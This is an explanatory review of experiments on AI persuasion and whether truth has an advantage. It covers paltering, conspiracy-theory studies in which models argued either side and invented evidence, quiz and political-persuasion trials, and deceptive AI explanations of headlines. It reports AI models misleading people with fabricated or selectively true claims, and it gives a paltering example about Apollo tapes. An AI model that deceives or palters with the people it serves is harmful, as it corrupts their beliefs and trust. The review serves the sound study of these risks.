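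Selecting evidence may be the most serious problem, because it can mislead people using only true statements, which is known as paltering. Suppose a study of the painkiller has an 80% chance of finding harm if the drug is harmful and a 5% chance if it is safe. An AI describes two real studies that found harm. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the drug was harmful, and who treats these studies as if they had not been selected, should multiply the odds of harm by (0.8 / 0.05)² = 256. This raises their belief to 97%.

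But suppose researchers have run 40 such studies and the AI would have mentioned any two that found harm. Even if the drug is safe, there is a 60% probability that at least two of the 40 found harm by chance. If it is harmful, at least two almost certainly did. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 / 0.6 = 1.7, and the reader should put the chance of harm at only 16%. Looking up the two studies wouldn't reveal the problem, since the AI described them accurately. The reader has to find out how many other studies there are and what they found.

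An argument that an AI wrote for one person is also harder to check than a headline that a million people have seen, because nobody else, including fact-checkers, may ever see it. The person can question the AI, which they can't do with a headline, but the answers come from the same persuader.

Some of these differences can also favor the truth. An AI can just as easily use a long, tailored argument to correct a mistaken belief, and an advocate for the truth usually has more real evidence to choose from. A longer argument for a false claim also has more places where it could contradict itself or something the listener knows. Length and tailoring could therefore raise t as well as q. Experiments in which an AI argues for both true and false claims can measure the resulting truth advantage, which the structure of an argument doesn't determine.

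Reasoning has also helped language models both persuade and resist persuasion. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling*, had models try to change each other's answers. On questions with a correct answer, models succeeded about 21 percentage points more often when they shared their written reasoning than when they kept it hidden. Models that reasoned before responding were 3 to 10 points less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

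But the reasoning didn't have to make sense to be persuasive. In one comparison, models' attempts at persuasion succeeded 46% of the time without sharing their reasoning and 66% with it. Meaningless padding of the same length worked nearly as well (62%), and repeating the conclusion worked better (71%). People would presumably notice padding, so the result may not apply to them.

### Should people refuse arguments they can't assess?

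If careful attention to a skilful argument can make people worse off, they might do better to ignore arguments they can't evaluate, however convincing. Scott Alexander defends a version of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and finding it obviously right, then reading a rebuttal and finding that obviously right too. Other fringe historians were just as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in this field, and that he should believe what professional historians believe.

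It can be reasonable to reject an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. Suppose an AI can produce an argument that a certain listener finds convincing for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Hearing a convincing argument then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which should raise a 50% belief to 51%. A listener learns less from being convinced when the persuader is more skilful at arguing for any claim, true or false.

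The model shows roughly when refusing to listen is better than listening. Hahn describes a common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between someone's belief and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. Suppose half of all claims are true and a listener starts at 50% on each. The table shows the listener's average score if they refuse to listen and if they listen with full engagement (E = 1).

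| | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Refuses to listen | 0.25 |
| Listens, q = 1 and t = 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Listens, q = 2 and t = 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Listens, q = 1 and t = 1.2 | 0.11 |

A listener with a weak truth signal gains almost nothing by listening to a moderately skilful advocate and is considerably worse off listening to a very skilful one. A more discerning listener loses a lot by refusing to listen. In the second row, giving the argument half as much weight (E = 0.5) lowers the error to 0.23, slightly better than either refusing to listen or giving the argument full weight.

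In practice, people who refuse an argument can usually rely on something better than chance. O'Keefe argues that relying on experts, or on what most people believe, can be rational when someone can't examine an issue closely. These shortcuts sometimes fail, as does careful evaluation of arguments.

How well the policy works therefore depends on whether a person's existing beliefs are true. Someone who trusts medical consensus and refuses to hear arguments against vaccines will usually be right, but someone who learned from friends that vaccines are dangerous can refuse arguments in the same way and will stay wrong. People may also apply the policy selectively, by deciding they can't assess an argument only when they dislike its conclusion.

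Widespread refusal to be persuaded by arguments would also make it harder for groups to reach the right answer. In the group experiments with logic puzzles, a single student with the right answer could persuade a unanimous majority because the others were willing to follow the argument. Expert consensus improves similarly when specialists accept good arguments against what they believe. Alexander limits the policy mainly to fields he knows little about, which avoids much of this problem because people who know a field can still change their minds.

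But people also have to know which arguments they can't assess. Alexander realized he couldn't assess some when he read several convincing theories that couldn't all be true. The Dutch students read only one side and overlooked the tutorials, so they had no reason to suspect they had missed anything.

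## Does truth have an advantage when an AI argues?

When an AI is free to invent evidence, it can persuade undecided people of a false claim about as well as a true one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models raised belief in conspiracy theories roughly as much as they lowered it. Truth had an advantage when the researchers told the models to use only accurate claims, and when they looked at what people would post online.

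### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. They then had a text conversation with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. The conversations typically lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants wrote about 120 words on average, while the AI wrote between 820 and 2,580, depending on the study.

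Believers and skeptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so it would be hard to compare an AI that persuades skeptics with one that persuades believers. Because everyone in these experiments started undecided, the researchers could assign the AI's side at random. However, the results don't show how firm believers or skeptics would respond.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the researchers told the model it could make up evidence, whichever side it argued for. In Study 3, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Study 4 again allowed made-up evidence and used four newer models from different companies. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI argued for. It leaves out one of the Study 4 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly wouldn't argue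 for the theories.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Study 2, standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Study 3, GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Study 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Study 4, Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two studies, the differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance. Participants shifted about as much when the arguments led them away from the truth as when the arguments led them toward it. In the model from the previous section, equal shifts mean that the truth signal, t, is about zero.

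The researchers treated the conspiracy theory as the false side, which is reasonable for claims like a faked moon landing. But they acknowledge that not all conspiracy theories are false, and some participants chose less settled questions, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The experiments are therefore a slightly imperfect test of truth against falsehood.

The averages also don't show that large shifts in belief were more common after arguments against a theory. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts. So the AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon one. The pattern was the same in Study 4.

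This may be a truth advantage for large changes of mind, but the scale could explain part of it. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. In Study 1, people who heard arguments against their theory started at 55 on average, slightly above the middle, so they had a little more room for large falls than for large rises.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half, while arguing against one remained nearly as effective as before. This gave truth a clear advantage of about 6 points, but much of it came from the model's behavior rather than people's ability to judge its arguments.

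In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't try to. Often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the truth advantage shrank to 3.1 points (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1). So about half of the advantage came from the model not arguing for the theory it was assigned. The rest seems to have come from weaker arguments, since a model that can't invent evidence has less evidence for a false theory.

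The model still raised belief in conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. *JANUS* (2026), on how language models distort facts, credits Rogers and colleagues (2017) with showing that people can mislead each other this way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims as ways a language model can mislead people through disregard for the truth.

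An AI can palter, or mislead with true statements, by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true claims side by side to imply something false. For example, an AI arguing that the moon landings were fake could accurately say that NASA erased its original Apollo 11 data tapes, without mentioning that recordings of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker who examined only that sentence would find no error.

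Paltering may have mattered even when the model was free to lie. Most of the claims GPT-4o made in favor of conspiracy theories were accurate. In Study 1, about 27% of them were probably false, compared with 12% of its claims against the theories. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate arguments for a theory, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

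That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which conversations would be accurate. A model can probably stay accurate more easily when a theory has some real evidence behind it, and such a theory may also be easier to argue for.

### How newer models behaved

Three of the four models in Study 4 promoted conspiracy theories effectively, with only their companies' default safeguards in place. When they were supposed to argue for the theory, Claude did so in 97% of conversations, Grok in 94% and Gemini in 88%. Claude and Grok changed people's beliefs somewhat more when arguing for the theory than against it, while Gemini changed them more when arguing against it.

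These three models made false claims far more often than GPT-4o had. About 41% of Claude's claims in favor of the theories were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. But Claude had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result gives no sign that making more false claims makes an AI more persuasive.

When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It openly refused in 16%, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The people it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

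A developer can therefore give truth a large advantage by building a model that won't argue for falsehoods, but this doesn't help when someone uses a different model. The advantage also doesn't show that people can tell good arguments from bad ones, because most of these participants never heard the bad ones.

### Can a correction undo the damage?

Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled. They told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, then had a second AI rebut the first AI's false claims. After this correction, participants believed their theory less than they had at the start, by about 6 points in Study 1 and 3 points in Study 2.

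This is encouraging, but belief fell by 12 or 13 points among people who had only heard arguments against their theory, so it was still better not to have been misled. The conditions for correction were also close to ideal. Outside an experiment, people may never find out that an AI misled them, but here the correction came immediately, addressed the specific claims each person had read, and began with an admission that the AI had been misleading.

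Without a correction, some of the effect would probably last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4o tried to change people's political opinions, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

### What people would post

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues counted ratings above 50 out of 100 as willingness to post. They used five language models to judge which side each post took, and checked a sample by hand.

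Truth had a large advantage here. After arguments against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22 points. After arguments for the theory, the share willing to post in favor of it rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically clear. In conversations where the model argued for its assigned side, arguments against a theory changed willingness to post about three times as much as arguments for it.

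Differences in belief can't explain this gap, because belief moved about equally in both directions. The gap was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved toward the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since most don't want to share false content and doing so can harm their reputation.

One reason to be cautious about calling this a truth advantage is that the study had no group that talked to an AI that wasn't trying to persuade them. Any long conversation about whether a theory is true might make people more reluctant to promote it. That reluctance would add to the effect of arguments against the theory and offset some of the effect of arguments for it, so the arguments against it would look stronger even if both were equally persuasive.

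The other is that conspiracy theories are disreputable as well as mostly false. If people hesitate to post them because of what others might think, respectable opinions have the advantage, and these are usually but not always true. A true claim that sounded like a conspiracy theory might spread just as poorly. Participants also only said what they would share, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such answers are a reasonable guide to behavior.

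### How people rated the AI, and who moved most

In Study 1, people rated the AI's arguments higher when it misled them by arguing for a conspiracy theory (an average of 4.1 out of 5) than when it argued against one (3.8). When it argued for the theory, they also thought it was more collaborative and gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be because they already found the theory partly credible, so an AI that argued for it seemed to be on their side. Study 2 gave similar results.

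In the first two studies, people rated the AI higher when it misled them by arguing for the theory. Costello and colleagues also pooled the ratings from all four studies, including only conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side. In that analysis, people rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher when it argued against the theory. Both results can be right only if people in the last two studies rated the AI much higher when it argued against the theory. The paper's discussion repeats only the first result, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer an AI that misleads them.

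The researchers then looked for characteristics that predicted how much the AI could change someone's beliefs. They measured this by the gap in belief change between similar people who heard opposite sides. The gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were least easily swayed and 39.1 points in the quarter who were most easily swayed.

Attitudes toward AI best predicted the size of the gap. It was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, because trusting people moved more in whichever direction the AI argued. It was 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in how often people used AI. Education protected people only slightly, reducing the gap by 1.6 points. Political views, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference.

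The paper doesn't report any measure of reflection, such as the CRT, among these predictors. Even the result for education is only about general resistance to persuasion, which can make people harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

Distrust has the same drawback. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economic policy held by 2,144 Americans. A short message claiming that the model was biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28% less effective, even though they were just as accurate. Telling people to distrust AI could therefore protect them from false arguments but also make some true ones less persuasive.

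### True and false answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are unusual claims, and most people have heard of the popular ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether an AI could persuade people of right and wrong answers to ordinary questions.

The researchers recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted about each question with another participant or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be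 helpful and that their partner might be an AI.

| | Correct answers | Change from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was more persuasive than the human participants whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by slightly more percentage points than its arguments for right answers raised it. But as Liu and colleagues point out, people who are right 70% of the time have much more room to get worse than to get better.

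We can allow for this by dividing each change by the share of answers Claude could have changed. Its arguments for right answers fixed about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone (12.2 out of 29.8 percentage points). Its arguments for wrong answers ruined about 22% of the answers people would have got right alone (15.1 out of 70.2). By this measure, truth had a considerable advantage. But in log-odds, which the previous section used, the two shifts are almost identical, at 0.69 for right answers and 0.65 for wrong ones.

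The share of changeable answers suggests that people who would have been right were harder to persuade than people who would have been wrong, while the percentage-point changes measure the effect on overall accuracy. If half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, quiz takers would average 69% correct, slightly worse than if they took the quiz alone. With human persuaders, they would average 70%, the same as alone. So people can resist false arguments better than true ones and still be no more accurate after hearing a mixture of both.

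A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a more worrying result. People who took this version alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. This time the harm was larger than the benefit in log-odds too (0.80 compared with 0.51).

People became better at resisting Claude's false arguments as the quiz went on. The chance that they gave the wrong answer Claude argued for fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't clearly decline. Some may have become more skeptical after noticing that Claude was wrong about things they knew. After quiz takers had stayed confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice less often, whether that advice was right or wrong (61% of the time, down from 73%).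 Human persuaders didn't lose influence in this way.

Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", more often than people did, and that persuaders who used these words more often were more successful. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that the words themselves persuaded anyone. Even if they did, an AI can sound certain about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one, so a confident style shouldn't give truth an advantage.

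*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined this quiz experiment with six other studies, for a total of 17,422 participants, and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied a lot between studies, partly because the models, subjects and types of conversation differed.

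### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

Political opinions often aren't true or false, but the claims people use to support them can be. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. The researchers used an AI system to fact-check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

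The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point.

Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

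Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make 22 factual claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

The inaccurate claims may not be what makes these models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. One model was also no more persuasive when they told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use real information. However, telling it to use made-up information increased its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

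A plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts making errors, while listeners respond to the amount of evidence without being able to check it. The number of claims would then be part of persuasive skill (q in the previous section's model) and help either side of a dispute.

### Why the size of the advantage varies

These experiments disagree about how much truth helps partly because some gave the models more freedom to invent evidence than others. An AI that can make up evidence can make a false claim look as well supported as a true one. If it has to be accurate, it can only use real evidence, and true claims usually have more of that. Listeners who respond to the strength of the evidence they see will then favor the truth, even if they couldn't have recognized a lie.

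But this advantage depends on the model following the instruction, and it may not do so equally well for every side. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, describes an experiment in which AI models argued for election candidates in several countries. Claims supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

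The truth advantage also depends on the listener's confidence. Jones and colleagues estimated that AI advisors had a truth advantage of only about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Confidence made people with the right answer much harder to persuade, but had less effect on people with the wrong one. Costello and colleagues chose participants who were unsure, so we would expect their experiments to show little truth advantage. People who are firmly convinced of something true might resist the same AI much better.

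The subject probably matters too, though the evidence is thin. In Study 1, belief that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job fell by 26 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 19 when it argued for it. For theories about election manipulation in the United States, belief fell by only 6 points and rose by 14. Only 43 and 56 people discussed these topics, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, a difference is plausible. An AI can explain at length why the World Trade Center collapsed, and a listener can follow much of the explanation. It is harder to prove that nobody secretly interfered with an election, and a listener who doesn't know how officials count and check votes would struggle to challenge an invented report of interference.

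## Do reflective people resist false AI arguments better?

Researchers have not yet found good evidence that reflective people resist an AI's false arguments more than its true ones. They have studied how three reflective traits relate to persuasion by AI, with different results. CRT scores made little difference, people who enjoy thinking were harder to persuade, and open-minded people were easier to persuade. These results are compatible because the studies used different mixtures of true and false arguments.

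### Resistance or discernment?

Suppose an AI's arguments move an unreflective listener 20 points toward the arguments' conclusion, whether it is true or false. The table shows three ways a reflective listener could differ.

| | Shift after a true argument | Shift after a false argument | Average shift | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreflective listener | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reflection brings general resistance | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
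| Reflection brings discernment | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Reflection brings more engagement with any argument | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A study that uses only false arguments can't distinguish general resistance from discernment, because both produce a 15-point shift. In a study that uses only true arguments, the most engaged listener would look the most reasonable, even though false arguments move that listener just as far as true ones.

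To separate these cases, researchers have to compare a trait's effect on how persuasive true arguments are with its effect on how persuasive false ones are, which takes a lot of data. Suppose half of the arguments are true, and let s be the standard error of the trait's effect within each half. The average of the two effects then has a standard error of s/√2, while the difference between them has a standard error of s√2, which is twice as large. Detecting a difference therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. A study large enough to show that a trait makes people harder to persuade can be much too small to show whether it makes them more discerning.

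### CRT scores and false explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used both true and false arguments. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, true or false, while others also saw a one- or two-sentence explanation.

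OpenAI's GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, wrote the explanations. For a false headline about Elon Musk offering to buy and delete Facebook, its explanation was just that Musk had offered to buy the company. Participants couldn't ask questions, so the experiment tested something between reading a headline and having a real argument.

The next table gives the average final ratings implied by the published regression coefficients.

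| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

A wrong label removed most of the gap in ratings between true and false headlines, and a wrong label with an explanation slightly reversed it. Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. That comparison is less informative because people usually lean toward the right answer already, which leaves honest explanations little room to change their ratings.

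Participants also answered three CRT questions. Without explanations, wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with correct labels. This effect was 0.10 points smaller for people who scored one standard deviation higher on the CRT, with a 95% interval from 0.24 smaller to 0.04 larger. So reflection may have given people some protection against wrong labels that came without explanations.

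Wrong verdicts with explanations raised belief in false headlines by 1.03 points, and the effect was 0.03 points larger for the higher scorers. The paper doesn't give an interval for this difference, but a rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent puts it between 0.08 points smaller and 0.14 points larger.

This null result suggests that scoring one standard deviation higher on the CRT reduced the effect of a false explanation by at most about 8%. The three-question test measures reflection poorly, so the real relationship may be stronger, but even doubling it would give a reduction of at most about 16%. The same study easily detected an influence of trust in AI. Each additional standard deviation of trust increased the effect of a wrong label on belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points.

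Danry and colleagues suggest several reasons why CRT scores didn't help. People may have deferred to the AI, or the explanations may have introduced facts they couldn't check. They also suggest that reflective people were already judging headlines about as well as they could. This is hard to accept, because false explanations made judgments much worse, which left reflective people plenty of room to do better than others.

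An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,192 participants because it includes a second group who judged trivia. In that group, wrong labels raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and explanations added almost nothing to that effect. CRT scores made no clear difference either. People may accept an answer without an explanation as readily as one with an explanation when they know little about the subject.

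### Knowledge and logic

Both versions of the paper say that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. The regression doesn't quite show this. The coefficient behind the claim (0.18) describes how the explanation changed the influence of self-rated knowledge. To find that influence, we have to add the other coefficients that involve knowledge:

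Wrong label alone: −0.11 − 0.05 = −0.16

Wrong label with explanation: −0.11 − 0.05 − 0.07 + 0.18 = −0.05

People who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.16 points less when they saw only a wrong label. When they saw an explanation, the difference shrank to 0.05 points, which is practically zero. The explanation seems to have removed the advantage of people who felt knowledgeable, without making them more gullible than others.

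Even this is uncertain, because participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's verdict. Those who accepted the AI's explanation may have felt better informed because of it.

People paid some attention to whether an explanation supported its conclusion: those the researchers classed as logically invalid were less persuasive than valid ones. In one clearly invalid explanation, for a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, GPT-3 offered a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign. One sentence in the 2024 version says that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, but the coefficient beside it is negative, and the published paper corrects the wording.

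The coefficients imply an average rating of about 2.58 for false headlines with valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 for those with invalid ones. The average was 2.39 when the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation. People therefore seem to have disregarded the invalid explanations but still given weight to the label. For true headlines that the AI called false, the validity of the explanation made almost no difference.

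These comparisons involve only 28 headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation. The headlines that got valid explanations may have been more believable for other reasons. A "valid" explanation could also repeat the headline as fact, as the one about Elon Musk did, so people may have been able to spot an invalid one just by seeing that it was about something else.

Danry and colleagues also had GPT-4 estimate how true each explanation's premises would seem to people, and how well they would seem to support the verdict. Belief in false headlines rose with the estimated support, but had no clear relationship with the estimated truth of the premises. This exploratory result fits the idea that people can check whether premises support a conclusion more easily than whether the premises are true.

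The researchers analyzed CRT scores and the explanations' validity separately. It would be useful to know whether high scorers were more likely to discount invalid explanations, since reflection alone could reveal the mistake in them.

### Open-mindedness and true arguments

People who weigh evidence carefully should be easier to persuade when the evidence is good. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why AI is good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, using two experiments with 2,193 American believers. Participants described a theory they believed and rated it from 0 to 100, and then an AI argued against it.

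In the standard conversation with GPT-4, average belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The model still described the theory as false, but used more stories and appeals to empathy.

Other changes made no clear difference. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, and by 13.8 when they asked it for shorter answers, which roughly halved their length. It fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so some of these changes may still matter a little.

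In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written for the participant by 11.8, and a conversation about an unrelated subject by 1.4.

These believers evidently responded to evidence and reasoning, which suggests they weren't just deferring to a machine or enjoying a friendly conversation. But people can respond to evidence without recognizing whether it is good. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an AI free to invent evidence raised undecided people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it.

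Costello and colleagues expected the AI to have a larger effect on people more willing to revise their beliefs. To test this, they reanalyzed one of their earlier experiments, in which 365 people discussed their conspiracy theory with an AI and 258 discussed something else. The AI's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of actively open-minded thinking (95% interval 0.5 to 6.9). It was about 12 points for people one standard deviation below average, which implies roughly 20 points for people one standard deviation above.

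The evidence for this link is weaker than the ordinary significance test (p = 0.009) suggests. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, is only 1.09, meaning the data are about equally likely whether or not open-mindedness matters. Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible beforehand, so a different assumption could give stronger support for the link.

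The researchers also measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation. One question asks whether people's beliefs are more important than the evidence against them, and someone who has recently given up a belief because of evidence might well answer it differently. Costello and colleagues found that average open-mindedness was about the same whether or not people had discussed their theory, which makes it less likely that the conversation changed people's answers. But the average could also have stayed the same if people who changed their minds rated themselves higher and people who didn't rated themselves lower.

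The AI only argued against conspiracy theories, so the position it argued for was nearly always true. If open-mindedness does increase the effect, the open-minded participants could be discerning, or they could simply engage more with any argument. To tell which, we would need to know how they respond when the AI argues for a conspiracy theory.

### Need for cognition and unreliable advisors

The AI experiments by Jones and colleagues included both true and false arguments. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. Depending on the group, the advisor argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth tested how much influence the advisor still had. The researchers warned all participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically.

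In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants in conversation.

| | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
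| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, being wrong every time did not make the advisor less persuasive. This estimate is imprecise because the two groups without feedback had only 97 people, but a good record could have multiplied the odds of persuasion by at most 1.6, compared with about 12 when people knew the answers. In another experiment without feedback, whose last question was one participants were unsure about, the advisor persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 89% after being wrong every time.

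This isn't necessarily a failure to reflect. The researchers made sure that participants got two of the first four questions wrong. An advisor that was always right agreed with their two right answers and disputed their two wrong ones, while an advisor that was always wrong did the opposite. Participants were very confident of all four answers, so both advisors seemed to be right equally often, and participants could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments.

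After the conversations in the first three experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion that included a measure of need for cognition. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. After a correction for testing all ten of the questionnaire's scales, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the corresponding result for changes in confidence was significant (p = 0.009).

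The analysis didn't estimate the effect of need for cognition separately for true and false arguments, so we can't tell whether people who enjoy thinking resisted arguments in general or were better at telling true from false. Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition were less willing to make the effort to answer a fluent argument full of information. That would make them easier to persuade of true answers too.

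The experiments would probably have missed a modest gain in discernment. The published result implies a standard error of about 1.4 points for the average effect, or about 2.8 for the difference between true and false arguments if the two were about equally common. If all of the resistance was to false arguments, the trait would reduce their success by 7.8 points, and the experiments would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trait reduced persuasion by 5.4 points for false arguments and 2.4 for true ones, that chance would fall to about 20%.

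The timing is a problem here too. By the time participants described how much they liked thinking, some had given in to the advisor several times, and those who received feedback had seen how often they were wrong. Either experience could have influenced their answers.

Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about physics or logic were about as easy to persuade on those subjects as anyone else, and those who rated themselves as knowing more about probability were slightly easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues conclude that being willing to think may be more useful than expertise. But their measure of expertise was poor. The self-ratings were only slightly related to whether people's first answers were right, and just 3% of them were "advanced". People who really know physics might be much harder to persuade.

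### Confidence and conversation

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the clearest truth advantage went with confidence in a first answer rather than with a reflective trait. Confidence is still a poor substitute for knowledge. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of these confident answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so confidence is probably a better guide elsewhere. But people tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, where they may have little protection.

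The third experiment also compared conversations to a hint that gave the AI's answer without any reasons. The next table shows how often people who got no feedback gave up their own answer in the first four rounds.

| | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |
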